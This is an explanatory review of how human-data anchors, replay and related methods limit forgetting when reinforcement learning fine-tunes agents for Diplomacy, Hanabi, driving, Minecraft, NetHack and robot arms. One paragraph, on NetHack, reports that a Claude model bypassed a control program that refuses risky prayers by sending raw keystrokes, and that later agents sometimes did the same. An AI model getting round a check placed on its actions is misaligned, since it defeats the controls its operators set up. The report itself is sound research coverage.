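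*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but its success in the full seven-player game depended on the other players behaving as it did. A single agent based on human data lost badly to six copies of DORA, while a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents based on human data.

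Starting from human games doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An earlier team trained a Diplomacy agent by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and its cooperation broke down. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) recounts that result and describes a different approach, piKL, which anchors the agent to a policy learned from human games while it is choosing its move.

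On each turn, piKL uses the imitation policy to propose up to 30 likely actions for each player, where one action is a full set of orders for that player's units. It then simulates the turn many times. In each round every player draws an action, and the algorithm works out how well each of a player's alternatives would have done against the others' choices. Write Q(a) for the average result of action a so far, τ(a) for its probability under the imitation policy, and λ for the strength of the anchor. The probability of drawing a in the next round is proportional to

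exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ).

κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds. Once it is negligible, the expression becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the anchored optimum from the theory, with λ in place of β. But Q depends on what the other players do, so the calculation has to find a set of policies that respond to one another.

Suppose people choose a cautious action 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold one's expected score is 0.02 higher. Under the odds formula, the probability of the bold action rises to only 12% at λ = 0.1, but to 45% at λ = 0.01 and nearly 100% at λ = 0.001. A strongly anchored agent's policy therefore predicts what people will do, but as the anchor weakens, the agent increasingly picks the action that scores best.

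In Diplomacy, piKL searches for strong moves while penalizing departures from human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Staying slightly closer to human play made the agent stronger, presumably because its plans relied on more realistic expectations of the other players.

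*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method in two ways. Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally attached to human habits, so the new version, DiL-piKL, draws a new λ for each player in each round. If the possible values are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the chance of the bold action in the example averages about 64%. The agent then uses a small λ for its own play. It models its opponents as a mixture of cautious and calculating players but chooses its own action mainly for the score.

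They also built this search into self-play training. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, kept the same human imitation policy as its anchor throughout. To test it, they filled the seven seats at random from a population of agents and calculated each player's share of the score, which depends on the square of its supply center count. An equal share would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score |
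|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Networks start from imitation | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | The same, and candidate moves in self-play keep coming from the imitation policy | 20% |
| Diplodocus | Anchored search throughout self-play | 28–29% |

Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the advantage from only starting from human play could be due to chance. DNVI-NPU has no KL penalty, but its candidate moves in self-play still come from human play, which limits how far training can drift. Its higher score suggests that even this partial limit helped, though Diplodocus gained far more.

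Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how well each policy predicted people's orders in about 630 unseen games. DNVI and DORA both diverged from human play as training went on, even though DNVI had started from a human-like policy. The Diplodocus version with the stronger anchor kept predicting people's orders accurately while its score improved. All agents used the same search method at test time when their scores were compared, which makes it more likely that the difference in scores arose during training.

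The earlier tests by Jacob and colleagues suggest that little human play survived reinforcement learning. DORA matched 29.1% of human orders without having seen a human game, so that much agreement can come from the demands of the game itself. DNVI-NPU matched 37.8%, only about nine points more, even though it started from imitation and chose from a restricted set of candidate moves.

Diplodocus also played against people in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six anonymous people, and each of four agents played 50 games. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The 14-point gap between DORA and the better Diplodocus is nearly three standard errors, but the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than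 the best people. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

DNVI didn't take part, so the tournament compares an anchored agent with one that had no human data. The games among agents and the prediction tests provide the evidence that starting from human play is not enough. The fourth agent, BRBot, had learned to get the best score against copies of the imitation policy. It averaged 23% even though its own moves weren't anchored to human play. Its training partners had kept to human conventions, so it had to learn to work with them.

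### Separating the start from the anchor

The StarCraft and Diplomacy results suggest that reinforcement learning quickly overwrites a human starting policy unless an anchor keeps pulling the agent back toward human play. But DNVI and Diplodocus differ in more than the anchor, and AlphaStar's ablation measured only playing strength. Recent studies of Hanabi and driving more clearly separate the effects of the starting policy and the anchor.

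Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. A hint can carry extra meaning if both players know the convention behind it. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained imitation policies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. They then trained these policies further with PPO in self-play, using an anchor.

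The anchored agents improved greatly and stayed close to human play. One three-player imitation policy scored zero in 76% of its games because it could not handle unfamiliar positions. Anchored reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.3%. In two-player games, the two anchored agents each predicted 63% of people's moves, three and eight percentage points less than the imitation policies they started from. They gave hints on 45% and 48% of the turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47% in the human games.

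Dizdarević and colleagues also varied the strength of the anchor. When they trained from the same imitation policy without an anchor, the resulting policies were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. This is close to a direct test of the pattern, since the starting policy stayed the same while the anchor changed.

In the driving study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite combination, an anchor without a human starting point. They trained simulated drivers from random behavior, with a reward of +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The anchor was a separate policy cloned from only 30 minutes of human driving. They then put the trained drivers among recorded human traffic.

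The drivers caused a collision in 0.7% of test scenarios with the anchor and 2.1% without it. The anchor also made them drive more like people. Their average trip went from 38 steps to 64, closer to a human pace, and they yielded more at intersections and kept a greater distance from the car ahead. Only 2% of the collisions they caused were above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the anchor. Agents can therefore learn human-like behavior without a human start, and in Hanabi a human start was not enough to produce it.

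Despite the improvement, drivers with the 30-minute anchor left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%. The recorded cars couldn't react to the agent, so the tests measure how well it fits in with traffic that ignores it, which is only part of getting along with human drivers.

In both studies the penalty was KL(τ ‖ π), with the imitation policy τ first, which is the reverse of the usual direction. If a behavior falls from 10% to 0.1%, this penalty is 0.37, compared with 0.10 in the usual direction. The difference could explain some of the human play that survived, although Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical in their search method.

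The benefit of anchoring also depends on the quality of the imitation policy. When Dizdarević and colleagues limited the human data to 1,858 two-player games, the anchored agent averaged 12.8 points with human-like partners standing in for people, compared with 10.2 for plain self-play. The best agent averaged 21.0 and used no human data. It was trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to stop agents from inventing private conventions during self-play. Despite its much lower score, the anchored agent predicted people's moves better than the off-belief agent did.

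Those partners were the large-data anchored agents, so a tournament with people might rank the methods differently. Even so, the result distinguishes playing like people from cooperating well with them. An agent can share many of a person's habits and still make serious mistakes, and another may work well with people it has never imitated if its play is clear and looks conventional.

Training with human-like partners is another alternative to an anchor. In the same Hanabi test, an agent that had trained alongside a cloned human policy scored 19.4, well above the anchored agent. Driving agents that trained directly among recorded human traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenarios with that traffic, and in 0.8–1.2% when surrounded by copies of themselves. Like BRBot in Diplomacy, these agents learned human conventions because their reward depended on partners who followed those conventions.

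Optimizing for reward can make an agent play more like people. Jacob and colleagues took a chess policy that imitated players rated around 1900 and added a short search for better moves, anchored to the original policy. This raised its accuracy at predicting those players' moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, probably because people also look ahead and pure imitation had captured this poorly. With the weakest anchor they tested, which let the search optimize more strongly, accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone.

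### Games where leaving human play costs nothing

The case for an anchor is much weaker in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. These games have an equilibrium strategy that, when neither side has a built-in advantage, won't lose on average against any opponent. For example, choosing each option a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against everyone. An agent that finds such a strategy by self-play doesn't need any information about how people play.

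For this reason, self-play without human data could produce superhuman play in chess, Go and two-player Diplomacy. People find some of the resulting moves hard to understand or learn from, but this doesn't lower the agent's score. An anchor to human play may even be harmful in these games. Jacob and colleagues prove that, in a two-player zero-sum game, piKL's average policy approaches an equilibrium only to within an error bound that grows in proportion to λ. A clever opponent may be able to exploit the human habits that the anchor preserves.

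StarCraft is also a two-player zero-sum game, yet AlphaStar badly needed human data. The guarantee applies only to a strategy that has reached equilibrium, and the agent trained without human data never came close to one. Human games supplied long sequences of actions that random play almost never finds, and the anchor kept the agent using enough of them to build on. With better exploration or far more computation, self-play might not need human games.

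More computation would not solve the problem in full Diplomacy, because an agent can score perfectly in self-play using conventions that no person follows. Self-play also produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, so the number of players does not explain the problem. Poker is highly adversarial, and its players have little reason to cooperate.

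## Why do agents lose skills they do not practice?

Many tasks have steps that must be done in order. A Minecraft player can't use a furnace before finding a tree, making a wooden pickaxe and digging up stone. An agent that has learned about furnaces from demonstrations has to keep that knowledge while it learns to gather wood and stone through reinforcement learning, which can take many thousands of episodes. Smelting isn't penalized during this time, but the skills share weights, so an update that improves tree chopping can also change what the agent would do at a furnace. Reinforcement learning can't correct that change until the agent reaches a furnace in some episode.

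### Minecraft: learning the first steps and losing the later ones

Baker and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate internet videos, then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. The agent could earn up to 8 points in total for the wood and stone items along the way, and up to 4 each for iron ore, iron ingots and an iron pickaxe. It earned 2.7 points for every diamond and 8 for every diamond pickaxe, with no limit on how many counted.

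The researchers compared two cloned policies as starting points for reinforcement learning. The foundation model had learned from all the video. The early-game model was the same network after extra cloning on videos chosen to show the opening minutes of a game, with descriptions such as "new world".

| Starting policy | Anchor | Reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
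| Foundation model | Yes | Near 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled after 100,000 episodes | Crafting table |

The agent that started from the foundation model collected iron ore and built furnaces, but never learned to smelt the ore. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model's probability of smelting was too low, even when it had the materials. Anchoring the agent to the foundation model can't fix this, because that model hardly ever smelts. Reward can't do much either, because rare behaviors are slow to learn.

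The agent got past this point when it started from the early-game model, which had extra cloning. It made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Skilled players with the same goal made iron pickaxes in 57% of episodes and found diamonds in 15%, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12% of episodes.

The starting policy that crafted more did worse after long reinforcement learning. Training the foundation model to imitate recordings of people building houses multiplied its rate of making crafting tables by 213, while training it on early-game videos multiplied that rate by 2.5. In a preliminary comparison, the house-building agent also improved faster at first under reinforcement learning, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game agent had overtaken it and showed signs of smelting iron. How often a policy makes common items may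 therefore be a poor guide to whether it has the rare behavior that a later step needs.

The agent trained without an anchor, shown in the last row of the table, obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the same four items that the early-game model could already get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues concluded that training on these items had made the agent lose skills needed later in the game, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it could earn any reward for them.

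This is plausible, but removing the anchor also changed other things. At the standard learning rate, the unanchored agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so Baker and colleagues tried five rates and used the best, which was about a seventh of the standard rate. The anchor therefore seems to have protected skills the agent was practicing as well as those it wasn't. It also guided exploration by replacing the bonus for random actions often used in reinforcement learning with a pull toward human actions. Without that pull, an agent might stall because it seldom tries the next step, even if it can still do it. Each result also came from a single training run.

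The anchor weakened during training. Its coefficient started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% per iteration, to about 0.027 after roughly 4,000 iterations. Baker and colleagues had found that the agent couldn't learn if the coefficient was too high and lost its skills if it was too low. Starting high protected skills the agent had not yet used, and lowering the coefficient let the reward dominate later in training.

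### Behavior off the path to diamonds

Even with this anchor, the agent lost much of what it had learned from people. In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several Minecraft agents on 30 short tasks, such as shearing sheep, sleeping in a bed and building a snow golem. When human judges compared videos of the attempts, the early-game model ranked above the version further trained with reinforcement learning. According to Cai and colleagues, the further-trained agent had lost the ability to do most tasks that weren't steps toward getting diamonds, and it began by looking for trees wherever they placed it.

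The ranking alone can't show that the agent had lost these skills, because the agent takes no instructions. If it always goes looking for trees, it will fail to shear a sheep even if it still knows how. Forgetting is also not the only possible cause. Episodes lasted ten minutes, so time spent on a sheep left less time for diamonds, and the reward may have trained the agent to avoid such detours.

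Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, examined the tuned agent more closely. The agent usually went to the nearest tree and chopped four logs. When they gave it enough logs at the start to make a crafting table, it once picked them up, dropped them and left to find trees. This happened again only after more than 500 further episodes. In most of the others, the agent crafted with the logs it had, so its routine was flexible enough to skip a step that was already done.

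In another test, researchers fenced in a villager wearing brown clothes under tree leaves. The agent punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The test doesn't show how much of this behavior came from reinforcement learning, since cloning alone could have taught the agent to attack brown shapes under leaves.

### Training only a few weights

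A simple way to try to protect a network's skills is to freeze most of its weights. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* with DECKARD, a Minecraft agent built on a cloned policy from Baker and colleagues. They inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, and left nearly all the original weights unchanged. Each set of adapters had 9.5 million weights, about 2% of the size of the full network.

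They also kept a KL anchor and found that it still mattered. They mention this only briefly and don't report scores with and without it, so the evidence is weaker than that from the Minecraft ablation. The finding makes sense, though, because the adapters sit in every layer and process every image, so they can change the agent's actions in any situation, including ones that never come up in training.

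Adapters do protect against another kind of loss. DECKARD has a separate set for each item it needs to collect, so training it to mine stone can't damage the adapters for chopping wood. It also gives the agent the required tools at the start of practice on each item. When learning to mine stone, for example, the agent starts with a wooden pickaxe and can practice mining at once.

### Near states and far states

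Baker and colleagues inferred forgetting from a lack of progress. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues measured it directly by placing agents in later parts of a task during training. They divided a task's situations, or states, into near and far. The agent often visits near states from the beginning of training. It must get through them to reach far states, so it seldom sees far states until it has learned to do that.

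In what researchers call a state coverage gap, an agent starts out skilled in the states it reaches late in a task but has never learned the earlier ones. For example, a robot arm that can pick up objects but has never opened a drawer may be given a new task in which the object is inside one. Early in training, every attempt ends at the closed drawer. The updates improve the arm's movements there, but they also change how it would grasp the object, because both skills use the same weights. The robot never gets to try a grasp, so no reward corrects the damage. By the time it can open the drawer, it has to learn grasping again.

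An imperfect cloning gap can arise even when the demonstrations covered the whole task. Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices to reach the far states. A demonstrator who gets each choice right 99% of the time reaches them in 82% of attempts, while a clone that gets each one right 90% of the time reaches them in only 12%. The clone may act well in the far states, but most of its training now comes from the near ones. Its skill in the far states can fade as updates correct its small mistakes in the near ones.

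Wołczyk and colleagues also built a model simple enough to show the interference exactly. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It sees a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w·o + b). Training changes only w and b. The agent has already learned the return trip, so it starts by walking left.

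The effect depends on c. If c = 0.1 and plain gradient descent, starting from zero, has trained the agent to step right only 0.7% of the time on the return trip, then b = −4.95 and w = −0.495. The agent learned mostly through b, which has the same effect on both trips, so it also steps right only 0.7% of the time on the way out. Training the agent on the outward trip until it steps right 95% of the time raises b to about 2.8. It would then step right 94% of the time on the return trip too, which takes it away from home.

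With c = 1, gradient descent makes w and b equally large. Changes to them during the outward trip then cancel out on the return trip, so the agent forgets nothing. The experiments followed the same pattern, and the agent forgot more when c was small. It also forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it took longer to start practicing the return trip.

### Four ways to retain a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four methods for preventing this loss. Write π* for the starting policy and π for the policy in training.

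Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights. The penalty is the sum of Fᵢ(θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)² over all weights, where θ*ᵢ is the starting value of a weight and θᵢ its current value. Fᵢ is larger for weights that have more effect on the action probabilities in the earlier task. EWC needs no old data during training, but it limits changes in behavior only indirectly, by limiting changes in the weights.

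Replay by cloning saves a set of states from the earlier training. Throughout reinforcement learning, it penalizes KL(π* ‖ π), the divergence between the earlier policy π* and the current policy π, in those states. The agent therefore keeps practicing its earlier behavior in them, even if it never reaches them in the new task. Some language-model developers similarly mix pretraining text into later training.

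Kickstarting uses the same penalty but computes it in the states that the current policy visits. Like the penalty that Baker and colleagues used, it anchors the current policy to the starting policy, which comes first in the KL divergence.

Episodic memory saves old actions and rewards along with the states, and mixes them into the reinforcement learning data. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy didn't take. In the robot experiment, 10,000 old samples made up a tenth of the memory the algorithm drew its training data from.

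### When the old skill lies beyond the new one

The robot experiment created a state coverage gap on purpose. In a single episode, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall, in sequence. At the start, the arm had fully mastered the last two stages but had no training on the first two.

Despite this head start, plain fine-tuning performed almost the same overall as training from scratch. While the arm learned to hammer and push, its success on the two stages it already knew collapsed, and it relearned them slowly once it reached them. With replay, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes, which would require about 95% success on each stage if the stages were independent. Episodic memory came second and EWC third, both well ahead of plain fine-tuning.

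After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, the arm's success rate on the final stage was already zero, although the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. A few wrong movements can make a long sequence fail. By 500,000 steps, the probabilities had fallen along all the recorded successful attempts. The arm eventually learned the stage again, but its new policy differed from the old one, so it had probably found a new solution rather than recovered the original.

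Wołczyk and colleagues then varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the known ones. They measured forward transfer, (A − A₀)/(1 − A₀), where A is the average success rate over training and A₀ is the same average for a network trained from scratch. If the averages are 46% and 40%, forward transfer is 0.1. A value of 0 means that the earlier training gave no advantage, and 1 means that the arm succeeded throughout. For pushing the object around the wall, the results were:

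| Method | One new stage first | Four new stages first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| EWC | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Replay | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The confidence interval for the 0.18 runs from −0.19 to 0.43, which includes zero, so even one unfamiliar stage may have removed the whole advantage. But when the known stages came first, plain fine-tuning forgot nothing and did as well as the retention methods, or slightly better. This comparison is the best evidence that lack of practice caused the loss, because the skills and the learning algorithm were the same, but the arm could use its old skills from the first episode.

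Replay worked even with 100 saved samples instead of 10,000. The arm kept enough skill to make progress, though its performance fell further at the start. A fairly small difference between the near and far states was also enough to cause forgetting. In another test, the unfamiliar stages were copies of the two known ones with a constant added to every number in the arm's observations. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, adding 0.1 caused some, and adding 1 made the arm forget both stages completely.

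Wołczyk and colleagues found a similar result in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They trained an agent to play from the seventh room onward, then had it play from the first room. They regularly placed it in the seventh room to check what it remembered. With plain fine-tuning, its success there dropped considerably. Success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching the room by itself, but never returned to its original level. Replay kept success in the seventh room stable and led to a higher final score.

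EWC preserved the agent's skill in Room 7 about as well, but the final score leveled off below that of plain fine-tuning, perhaps because EWC's penalty on weight changes also limits new learning. When the earlier training began at Room 14 instead, replay didn't prevent the initial loss of skill, although the agent still scored higher than with plain fine-tuning.

### NetHack: when an anchor is enough

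In NetHack, players explore a dungeon of more than 50 levels that is generated anew for each game. They must fight monsters, find food and choose when to go deeper, and a single mistake can end the game. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that others had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program, on 115 billion recorded steps. It was the best neural network for the game at the time and scored about 5,200 points, but it rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend went much deeper. States past the first level were therefore far states for the network, even though its demonstrations had included them.

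Reinforcement learning rewarded increases in the game score. The final agents had these averages over 1,000 games:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Cloned starting policy | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| With EWC | 3,976 |
| With replay | 7,610 |
| With kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning lost nearly all the benefit of the demonstrations and ended with a lower score than training from scratch. Kickstarting doubled the original score. To test the far states separately, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games in which AutoAscend had reached the fourth level and had each agent continue from there. Agents trained with replay or kickstarting kept playing better on that level than agents trained with plain fine-tuning, while EWC helped only for a time.

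Forgetting in the far states probably explains only part of the collapse. The cloned policy seldom left the first level, so it must have earned much of its score there. The fall in score from 5,218 to 647 therefore suggests that training also damaged behavior in states the agent kept visiting. The same thing seems to have happened in Minecraft, where the unanchored agent failed to learn to collect logs at the standard learning rate. An anchor appears both to limit harmful updates in familiar states and to preserve skills for later ones.

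Kickstarting was the best method in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, because the starting policies differed in what they knew about the near states. In NetHack, the clone already played the first level fairly well, so staying close to it there was useful. As the agent survived longer and went deeper, the penalty for departing from the clone began to apply on the deeper levels too, before the agent had lost its skill there.

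The robot's starting policy had never learned to hammer, so its actions at the nail were worthless as a guide. Suppose it chose the right movement 1% of the time. Raising this to 90% would incur a kickstarting penalty of about 2.2, although the task requires exactly this change. Meanwhile, the robot could forget how to push around the wall without any penalty, because it couldn't reach the wall yet. Replay uses saved states only from the stages the robot had mastered, so it leaves hammering free to change while keeping the robot in practice at pushing around the wall.

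Minecraft is closer to NetHack in this respect. The videos showed people at every stage of the game, so the cloned agent's behavior near the trees was worth preserving. This may be why Baker and colleagues only needed to anchor the agent to its cloned behavior in the states it visited, even though smelting and diamonds come much later in the game.

A penalty that applies only in the states an agent visits can fail to preserve a skill in a game like NetHack. The NetHack dungeon has a side branch called Sokoban, where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders. Solving them earns no immediate reward but provides equipment that helps later. The kickstarted agent didn't reach Sokoban early in training, so the penalty never applied there and the agent struggled to keep the skill. Replay continued to train the agent on the puzzles from AutoAscend's games. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest combining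 kickstarting with replay.

In these experiments, the kickstarting penalty also faded over time, while the replay penalty stayed constant. This gave the kickstarted agent more freedom to improve on the clone, which might account for part of its higher score. That freedom matters because preserving the starting policy's behavior where it plays badly stops the agent from improving. But it is hard to decide what to preserve, since a skill that looks useless for thousands of steps can turn out to be valuable, as in Sokoban.

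These experiments used small networks. The NetHack agent had 33 million weights and the robot networks had far fewer. Wołczyk and colleagues found no clear relation between size and forgetting across several sizes of robot network, but they didn't test models with over a billion weights. Large robot models forget much less. Shenfeld and colleagues have since found that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in language models and large robot models. In their experiments, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies, measured on the new task.

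### Minecraft and NetHack since then

Language-model agents have progressed far beyond the diamond pickaxe. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a complete win. It also cites an earlier run, from September 2026, in which another language-model agent defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Success depends heavily on how much the agent can see. In *EviCraft* (2026), two smaller models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, each reached diamonds in 32% of runs in the benchmark's main setting. In an easier setting, they did so in 90% and 76% of runs, respectively. These results don't measure which skills training has removed.

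NetHack has proved harder. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on the game without training them on it. They measured progress using the deepest dungeon level and the experience level each agent reached. The models averaged 0.7% when they chose individual keypresses and 2% when they could use 78 programmed skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. Even the strongest model, GPT-5, was far from completing the game.

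Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller language models with PPO. Averaged over the two, the gain in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with programmed skills as with individual keypresses. The researchers didn't test for forgetting, but training can't damage these skills, however rarely the model uses them, because they are fixed programs outside the network. Training can still change how often the model chooses each one.

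*Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives an example of an agent failing to use a stored skill. Praying in NetHack heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. Claude Opus 5.5 played through a control program that refuses risky prayers, but in one early game it bypassed the program by sending keystrokes directly, and died with a score of 576. The agent's files later included a rule to pray only through the program, and in a game at the tenth checkpoint it waited until prayer was safe and scored 25,822. Two games can't establish an average, especially in NetHack, where single games by Wołczyk and colleagues' best agent ranged from about 1,000 points to 50,000. Even with the program and the rule, later agents sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

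## Why do large robot models forget so little?

The Minecraft and NetHack agents lost skills they weren't practicing unless their developers added an anchor or replay. Large robot models often keep such skills without either. These models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, teach it to imitate demonstrations from many robots, fine-tune it on demonstrations of the target tasks, and then apply reinforcement learning.

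### Five tasks in a row

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained VLAs in a way that normally causes severe forgetting. A simulated robot arm learned five tasks one after another, without returning to earlier ones and without an anchor. The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In libero-spatial, the arm moves a black bowl onto a plate from different starting places, such as on a cookie box or in a drawer. In libero-object, the arm puts different groceries in a basket. The libero-long-horizon tasks have several steps, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it.

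The model first imitated a few demonstrations, only ten for libero-spatial, so that it sometimes succeeded. It then trained with GRPO on each task for 10,240 episodes, or 5,120 for the long-horizon tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Hu and colleagues didn't train the model's original weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

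W = W₀ + BA.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The adapters for the whole model had about 100 million weights.

The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in a task's success rate from right after training on it to the end of the whole sequence, averaged over all tasks but the last. If one of these four tasks falls from 90% to 80% and the others stay the same, forgetting is 2.5 points. A negative value means later training improved performance on the earlier tasks. The researchers also tested five tasks from each set that were never included in the reinforcement learning.

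| Tasks | Final success | Change from start | Forgetting | Change on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libero-spatial | 81.2% | +24.3 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| libero-object | 93.2% | +37.6 | 1.0 | +5.8 |
| libero-long-horizon | 89.8% | +6.8 | −2.4 | +3.3 |

These are averages over three runs, and all changes are in percentage points. The forgetting on libero-spatial is smaller than its standard error of 0.5. Training on all five tasks at once gave success rates 0.7 to 4.6 points higher. On libero-spatial, doubling the number of episodes on the weakest task closed that gap.

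EWC, which had protected a small robot arm's skills, made these models worse, lowering final success to 66.1% on libero-spatial, 82.6% on libero-object and 86.6% on the long-horizon tasks. Plain training had caused almost no forgetting, so EWC's penalty on weight changes mostly limited new learning. Replaying expert demonstrations didn't help either.

The pattern held when Hu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, moved the camera or trained on 30 tasks in a row. It also held for two other VLAs in other simulators. But they chose training tasks at which the model already sometimes succeeded, so it could earn reward from the start. They also measured only success, which can stay the same while the robot's movements change.

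### Training in one place, testing in others

Alibaba's Qwen Team found similar retention across a wider range of tests. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a single model for robot arms, humanoid robots and navigation. After fine-tuning it on many tasks, the team ran reinforcement learning only in SimplerEnv, a simulator of tabletop tasks. Success there rose from 70.8% to 73.7%. The six other success rates the team reported changed by between −0.2 and +0.9 points. One of these tests used objects in motion, which the reinforcement learning had never included.

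The gain in SimplerEnv was only 2.9 points, so this is a mild test of forgetting. A policy that changes little on the task it is learning may also change little on other tasks.

*π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains with two VLAs, π₀ and π₀.₅. On a set of 4,352 pick-and-place combinations, reinforcement learning raised π₀.₅'s success from 40.1% to 90.9%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and starting positions, success rose from 26.4% to 49.3%. In another test, where the robot had to follow five instructions in a row, training in three simulated rooms raised its success in a fourth room from 61.3% to 79.1%.

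These gains didn't carry over to new goals. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 45 tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and tested it on five others. Success rose on the 45 tasks but fluctuated without clearly improving on the other five. The model still kept the skills it had learned from imitation.

The experiment's design may have helped the model keep its earlier skills. Chen and colleagues froze the part of the model that processes images and language, and trained only the 300 million weights, out of 3.3 billion, that generate actions. Training therefore couldn't damage the model's ability to recognize a drawer, though it could still have changed what the robot did when it saw one.

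### What brings forgetting back

Hu and colleagues looked for the cause of their result by changing one part of the method at a time on libero-spatial. They either replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of 432 demonstrations, replaced the VLA with a network with 12 million weights that had learned from only 30 demonstrations, or trained all the VLA's weights instead of adapters.

| Version | Success at start | Success at end | Forgetting | Untrained tasks at end |
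|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Small network | 66.8% | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| All weights trained | 56.9% | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

They concluded that large-scale pretraining, adapters and on-policy learning are all necessary to keep forgetting low. The evidence is strongest for on-policy learning. When the VLA learned by imitation instead, its success rate on the first four tasks later fell by an average of 78.7 percentage points, so it must have averaged at least 78.7% on those tasks beforehand.

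The other two versions seem to have had trouble learning at all. The small network's final average over five tasks was 13.1%, so it averaged at most 16.4% on the first four. Adding back the 11.4 points it forgot gives an average of at most 27.8% right after training on each task, far below where it started. Reinforcement learning therefore damaged its performance even on the tasks it was practicing, much as plain fine-tuning did to the NetHack agent. The same calculation gives at most 50% for the version with all weights trained, so that version improved little, if at all.

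An unsuitable learning rate could explain part of this. Hu and colleagues kept the same rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, when they switched from adapters to training all the weights. Chen and colleagues used a quarter of that rate in most of their π₀ and π₀.₅ runs. When they added adapters to the previously frozen part of π₀, they matched their earlier results only after cutting the rate to a fifth of its usual value and halving the number of updates. A lower rate might also have made Hu and colleagues' run succeed, but they didn't test one in their ablation.

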